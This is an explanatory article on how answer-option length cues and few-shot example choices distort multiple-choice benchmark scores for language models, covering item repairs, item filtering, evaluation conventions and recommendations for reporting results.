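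The 6.58-point drop overstates how much the original cue raised the score, because the repairs reversed the cue instead of removing it. Suppose a model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer. Its guesses are always right on the original items and always wrong on the repaired ones. If the options were equally long, it would still guess correctly 20% to 25% of the time. On this assumption, the original cue added about five points.

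The effect on a whole benchmark would be even smaller. The correct option is longer than every other option in 21.6% of the questions in the six datasets. If repairing all of these questions lowered accuracy on them as much as it did on the ones already repaired, the total score would fall by about 1.4 points.

#### Control tests

The rewritten distractors differ from the originals in wording as well as length, so Wang and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, shorten the correct option and leave the distractors unchanged. The models under test saw only the options.

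| Control | Pairs | Measure | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option shortened | 306 | Choice of the correct option | −6.79 |
| Shortened until no longer the only longest | 71 | Choice of the longest distractor | +4.82 |
| Text identical in both versions | 21 | Choice of the correct option | −0.27 |

The last row shows that repeated runs alone produce almost no change. The second row is good evidence that length has an effect, because the models chose a distractor more often even though nobody had edited it.

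The first row is harder to interpret. In about 214 of the 306 pairs, the correct option apparently became shorter but was still the longest. If scores fell only because the correct option was no longer the longest, the 71 pairs where this happened would need an average drop of about 29 points to produce the overall average of 6.79. A smaller lead in length may also lower scores, or the shorter options may have lost convincing details.

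In unedited items with a long distractor, the models chose that distractor more often the more its length exceeded that of the other options. Rewriting can't explain this result, but long distractors may also be more plausible for reasons other than length.

Rewording a distractor may make models more likely to choose it, even without extra length. In another repair, Wang and colleagues gave distractors the same grammatical structure as the correct option, for instance a similar phrase about location. They then set aside the items in which this had created a new longest option. In the remaining 39, models' rate of choosing the edited distractors still rose by 2.7 points relative to the unchanged ones. The corresponding figure for the length repairs is 12.3 points, so rewording could explain some of those repairs' effect but probably not most of it.

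#### Medical accuracy and remaining risks

Lengthening a distractor can accidentally make it true. If a designer changed "It loses energy" in the gas question to "It loses energy to the walls of its container", the option would be correct for a gas that is hotter than the walls. Such mistakes are even easier to make with medical wording.

Clinicians and medically trained annotators checked 150 repairs, 50 of which targeted length cues and 100 other cues. They judged 142 medically valid, had minor concerns about eight and rejected none. They also judged that 91 repairs reduced the cue, 57 partially reduced it and two did not. Although none of the 50 length repairs was rejected, up to about 6% of all length repairs, or about 18 of the 306, could still be invalid.

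Wang and colleagues warn that the edits may also have made items less fluent or changed their difficulty, and they call for complete expert review before release. Models could also exploit the reversed cue. Always choosing the longest option now scores 0% on these items, so a model that learned to avoid it would raise its chance of guessing correctly on a five-option question from one in five to one in four. Designers could prevent this by repairing only four of every five such items, which would leave the longest option correct as often as expected by chance.

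Rewriting can also introduce different faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues asked three models to correct writing errors in TruthfulQA. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the items gained a new error.

MMLU-Pro shows a similar problem with distractors written by models. BenchMarker found that the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes. The answer is "zero", but a model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same. Such items lower the score without making the test a better measure of knowledge.

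### Removing items

Dropping an item removes its cue completely and needs no rewriting. O'Brien and colleagues dropped items from WMDP-Bio because they wanted to measure whether models lacked dangerous biological knowledge. They showed three models only the answer options for each of the 1,273 questions and removed the 405 questions that all three got right. The remaining 868 form WMDP-Bio Robust.

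If the models had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20 questions. They agreed far more often, so most of the 405 questions contain cues that all three models use, or options that they can identify as true.

Their options-only accuracy on the 868 remaining questions follows from these figures:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|
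| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.7% | 33.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.1% | 26.8% |

These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the filter removes only questions that these models answered correctly, so their scores were bound to drop sharply. Another model might still do much better, and only a test with a model that had no part in the selection would show how well the filter works.

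The filter also discards questions that measure knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and others on text with material about dangerous biology removed. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent with the questions visible.

| Training text | All questions | 405 removed | 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
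| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The models may have scored high on the removed questions because these were easier, though O'Brien and colleagues see the scores as confirmation that the questions contain exploitable patterns. Filtering the training text also lowered the models' scores on the removed questions by 17 to 24 points, which would be surprising if they had answered by length alone. Knowledge of biology evidently helped, whether the models used it to answer the question or to recognise a true option.

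A designer concerned only about length could remove questions until the longest option is correct no more often than chance. At O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 46%, that would mean dropping about 356 questions whose longest option is correct, nearly as many as the 405. Giving questions whose longest option is correct less weight in the score would have the same effect on the cue and keep every question.

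O'Brien and colleagues also made a version that leaves the list of options out of the prompt and scores the probability of each option's text, so the model can't compare the options. They had to exclude 197 questions that make no sense without the full list, such as those with "All of the above". The score in this version depends on how the probabilities are corrected for length.

Removing items from a benchmark can raise the share of remaining items that have other faults. In GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, BenchMarker found conspicuous differences in option length in 43% of items, down from 52% in HellaSwag. But the share of items with grammatical mismatches between question and options rose from 68% to 79%.

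Selecting items that models get wrong can also raise the share of faulty questions. Wang and colleagues built a separate benchmark, also called MedQA-MM, from 1,000 of 4,432 questions, partly by choosing hard ones that seemed to depend on the image. Options-only accuracy was 12.3%, although guessing would give at least 20%. The options may still contain cues, because the selection may have favoured items whose cues point to a wrong option, and unusable answers also count as errors. Medical experts examined 70 wrong answers on the benchmark and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the questions or data.

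## How should an evaluator choose, check and report the examples?

Test designers can repair faulty items, but an evaluator running a finished test can usually change only the prompt. Widely used standards have different rules for choosing the examples, and these rules do not cover the length of the options.

### Four conventions

The table compares HELM, a broad test suite described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), with OLMES, MERA and EleutherAI's testing program, lm-evaluation-harness.

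| Convention | Number of examples | Selection | What the rule controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 5 | Random, then fixed for all test items | Coverage of answer classes in classification tasks |
| OLMES | 5 | By hand, then fixed | Clarity, topics and answer letters |
| lm-evaluation-harness | 0 unless the user sets a number | Random by default | Only the number |
| MERA | 0 to 5, depending on the task | Fixed for each task | Reproducibility and prompt length |

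HELM uses the same examples for every item in a run and runs each test three times, with a new draw of examples each time. It describes a fixed set as more realistic than new examples for every item, presumably because a user with five solved questions has no others to choose from. HELM acknowledges that this makes the score depend more on which examples are drawn, and uses the three runs to estimate how much. Three runs give only a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to six times that value, compared with 0.7 to 1.8 times for ten runs.

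OLMES relies on carefully chosen examples instead of repetition. Gu and colleagues read each benchmark's training set from the start in batches of ten, and ordered the examples they kept so that the first five covered the answer letters. To see how much the choice mattered, they replaced three of the five with others chosen by the same rules, and tested five models on three benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0.8 points on average and by 2.6 at most.

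That supports using a single set when models' scores are far apart. But the experiment had only one replacement set, which shared two examples with the original, so it probably understates how much scores vary with the choice of examples. Gu and colleagues expect larger differences with random examples, which can have unbalanced answer letters or come from faulty training questions.

Users of lm-evaluation-harness make most of these decisions themselves. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the program can draw examples at random or take the first ones in the pool. Taking the first ones is for benchmarks with a standard set in a standard order, such as MMLU, according to a comment in related code on Hugging Face. Users can also write the examples into the configuration.

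Fenogenova and colleagues explain why the number of examples in MERA varies by task. Multiple-choice tasks get five, partly to follow MMLU and partly because models did best with four or five on an earlier Russian benchmark. Most arithmetic tasks get five because that worked better than none on the training questions. Tasks with long texts get none, so that the prompt fits into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once.

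Some of these reasons are based on evidence and others on convention. The best number of examples also depends on the model. In Tang and colleagues' tests on software requirements, four of the seven models did best on the larger dataset with about five to 20 examples, and their performance slowly declined as more were added. Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model got worse from the start.

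### A procedure in seven steps

1. **State the claim that the score must support.** If the claim is that one model knows more biology than another, the examples should supply as little biology as possible. Matched examples are fair if the claim is about answering with the help of solved questions.

2. **Separate the example pool from the test items.** Software does not always do this. As lm-evaluation-harness' *your first task* explains, the program scores a benchmark's validation questions if there is no test set. An evaluator who also takes the examples from the validation questions is then drawing them from the test. The program lighteval, from Hugging Face, can fall back on the evaluation questions when it has no other examples. The consequences can be severe. When Alzahrani and colleagues put the test item itself in the prompt with its correct answer, models read the answer off. With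 a wrong answer in the prompt, models of every size went wrong.

3. **Remove near-duplicates.** The program flexeval, from SB Intuitions, checks whether an example has the same input as the test item, which catches exact copies but not reworded ones. To find those, the evaluator can compute the similarity of every pool question to every test item, sort the pairs and read the most similar ones. Deleting the pool question keeps the test the same for everyone. Questions that differ in one decisive word, such as "closest" and "farthest", should count as near-duplicates too.

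4. **Choose a rule that never uses the test item's correct answer.** This also excludes type labels that depend on the answer.

5. **Audit the chosen examples** for patterns in the letters and lengths of their correct options.

6. **Run several sets, and give every model the same ones.** The evaluator can change the whole set between runs or draw new examples for each item, as in instance-level randomization. BioCypher's *Few-Shot Examples* describes a convenient way to make the second method reproducible. The question's ID serves as the random seed, so the same question always gets the same examples. A rerun would repeat the draw, however, so an evaluator who wants to measure the spread has to combine the ID with a run number.

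7. **Report the average and the spread** instead of the best run.

### Auditing letters and lengths

Suppose a random draw produces these four invented examples. A length rank of 1 means the correct option has the most words of the four options, and a rank of 4 means it has the fewest.

| Question | A | B | C | D | Correct | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why do some birds fly south in autumn? | To lay eggs | To find food during the winter months | To avoid larger birds | For exercise | B | 1 |
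| What makes bread dough rise? | Salt | Carbon dioxide released by the yeast | Melting butter | Heat from kneading | B | 1 |
| Why does the Moon seem to change shape? | Clouds cover it | The Earth's shadow falls on it | We see different parts of its sunlit half | It spins | C | 1 |
| What is the main job of the heart? | To digest food | To pump blood around the body | To clean the air that enters the lungs | To think | B | 2 |

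The correct answer is B three times and the longest option three times. The correct options average 6.8 words and the distractors 3.3. A model could learn from this prompt to prefer B, long options or both.

Rearranging the options changes the correct letter but not the length rank. To balance the ranks, the evaluator has to replace two of the three examples whose correct option is the longest. Here, questions about rust and the solar system replace those about dough and the Moon:

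| Question | A | B | C | D | Correct | Length rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What makes iron rust? | Oxygen and water | Tiny insects that eat metal | Sunlight | Friction between the iron and the air | A | 3 |
| Why do some birds fly south in autumn? | To lay eggs | For exercise | To avoid larger birds | To find food during the winter months | D | 1 |
| What is the main job of the heart? | To digest food | To pump blood around the body | To clean the air that enters the lungs | To think | B | 2 |
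| What lies at the centre of the solar system? | The planet Earth | The point between Earth and Mars | The Sun | A large black hole | C | 4 |

Every letter and every rank now occurs once, and correct options average 4.5 words and distractors 4.0. The order of the examples also matters, because if the answers ran A, B, C, D, a model might continue the pattern and answer A next.

Four examples can cover each rank once and eight can cover each rank twice, but five cannot cover them equally. An evaluator who needs five examples to match published results can use several sets and repeat a different rank in each, so that the ranks balance over the whole experiment. The same applies to the letters.

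Random selection rarely produces a balanced set. If each rank is equally likely, four random examples cover all four ranks in 4!/4⁴ = 9% of draws. They cover all ranks and all letters in less than 1%. A program can balance the set by sorting the pool into four groups by length rank, drawing one example from each group, rearranging the options and shuffling the examples. This also works when examples are drawn separately for each test item, and it reveals nothing about the item because the draw does not depend on it.

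Some examples are hard to balance. Options such as "All of the above" or "Both A and B" stop making sense when they are moved. Options can also tie in length. In the ARC-Challenge prompt that Gu and colleagues publish, the correct answer to the first question is "dry palms", which ties with "wet palms" for shortest. The simplest solution is to leave such questions out of the pool, if the pool is large enough.

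Balancing the length ranks is only a precaution, since their effect on multiple-choice scores is still unknown. Using identical option labels does not replace this balancing, because the labels do not control for length.

### Which rule suits which purpose?

The best default for comparing models' knowledge is to draw new examples at random for each item, balance their answer letters and length ranks, and give every model the same prompts. HELM's fixed sets suit a narrower claim about how well a model does with five particular examples, and they need more runs for the same precision.

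**To estimate the best a model can do**, an evaluator needs to search over selection rules and numbers of examples separately for each model, and to include matched examples in the search. The prompt with the highest score may have come first partly by chance. If five sets of examples are equally good and their measured scores differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The evaluator should therefore choose the prompt on one group of questions and report its score on another.

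**Tracking a model during training** requires identical prompts at every stage, because a change in score caused by new examples could be mistaken for progress or a setback. The examples can be the same for all items or chosen once for each item. Two or three sets are safer than one, since a set may suit the model better late in training than early on.

The scoring method needs just as much care. Gu and colleagues scored OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU throughout its training, both by letter and by option text. Its letter scores stayed near chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its text scores were already rising. Anyone who saw only the letter scores would have concluded that the model suddenly acquired knowledge, when it had mainly learned the format. Plotting both scores throughout training avoids this mistake.

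**Measuring a hazardous ability** is harder because a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards, while one that is too high could lead to needless restrictions. No single selection rule protects against both errors, so the evaluator should run one test with balanced random examples, to estimate what the model knows, and another with the best prompt from a search, to estimate what a determined user could get out of it.

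Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model scores above 60% on a four-option biology test in which the longest option is correct for 42% of items. The model scores 57% with random examples and 64% with the best prompt. With that prompt, it correctly answers 81% of the items whose longest option is correct and 52% of the others. If length gave no hint, the longest option would be correct for 25% of items, and the same accuracies would give a score of 0.25 × 81 + 0.75 × 52 = 59%. Most of the gain over random examples may therefore come from the length cue.

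But 59% is too close to the limit to be reassuring when the usual error is a point or two, and the developer would have good reason to add the safeguards anyway. The evaluator also needs to count refusals and unreadable answers separately. If they are marked wrong, a model that can answer correctly but refuses to will look harmless.

### What should a report of the results contain?

Readers can learn little about how a score was produced from the number of examples alone. Gu and colleagues found two published results for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge": 60.2% from scoring the option text and 78.6% from scoring the letter. Likewise, the command for running five examples in lm-evaluation-harness' *CLI Reference* does not record which five are used.

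Even a "zero-shot" prompt may contain examples. AISBench, another testing program, has a setting that retrieves no examples, but according to its documentation, the prompt template may already include some. An evaluator can check by printing one complete prompt.

A report should also give:

- the source and size of the example pool, and how the evaluator removed near-duplicates
- the selection rule, the random seeds and whether the examples change from item to item
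- the letters and length ranks of the examples' correct options
- the scoring method and the share of unreadable answers
- the number of runs, the average score and the standard deviation between runs
- the score without examples, and separate scores for items where the longest option is correct and where it is not.

If the model samples its answers at random, the report also needs to give the seed used for sampling. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), changing only this seed sometimes let a small model match or beat a larger one.

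A short statement can hold most of this information. The model and figures here are invented:

> Model X answered 66.1% of 1,000 four-option science questions correctly, averaged over five runs (standard deviation between runs 0.5 points; standard error from the choice of questions about 1.5 points). Each prompt had four examples from a separate pool of 400 questions, after 12 near-duplicates of test items were removed. A program drew new examples for each test item without using that item's answer, and all models received the same prompts. Across the four examples in a prompt, the correct option took each letter once and each length rank once. Scoring compared the probabilities of the four letters, so every answer was readable. Accuracy was 70.3% on the 300 items whose longest option is correct and 64.3% on the others. Correcting for length, by weighting the items as if the longest option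 were correct in a quarter of them, gives an overall accuracy of 65.8%. Without examples, the model scored 64.9%. The code, seeds and a complete prompt are available.

A reader can see from this that the examples added about one point and that length made little difference. A rival model with 67% would not be clearly better unless it led consistently when both models were compared on the same items.

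### When is it better to leave the examples out?

Testing without examples is the better choice when the claim is about a model that people will use without them, such as a chatbot that answers medical questions. It also makes sense for reasoning models, which sometimes do worse with examples, and for tests with no separate pool of questions to draw examples from. MERA leaves examples out of its ethics tasks because they have no such pool, and out of three classification tasks because models already did well without them.

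Leaving the examples out removes any pattern they could carry, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose or balance them. But any length cue in the test items remains, and leaving the examples out is a bigger drawback with base models, whose low scores may only reflect an unfamiliar format.

A model's preference for certain letters or positions can also become stronger without examples. Alzahrani and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on MMLU without examples, and it scored 66.4% when the correct option was always at A and 23.4% when it was always at D. In their experiments, adding examples reduced such preferences, even when the examples were trivial or came from another subject.

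Trivial examples are a useful compromise when the score should measure knowledge. In a biology test, for example, an easy question about the wording of a sentence shows the model how to answer without teaching it any biology. The evaluator still has to balance the answer letters and the lengths, but can write the questions to fit.
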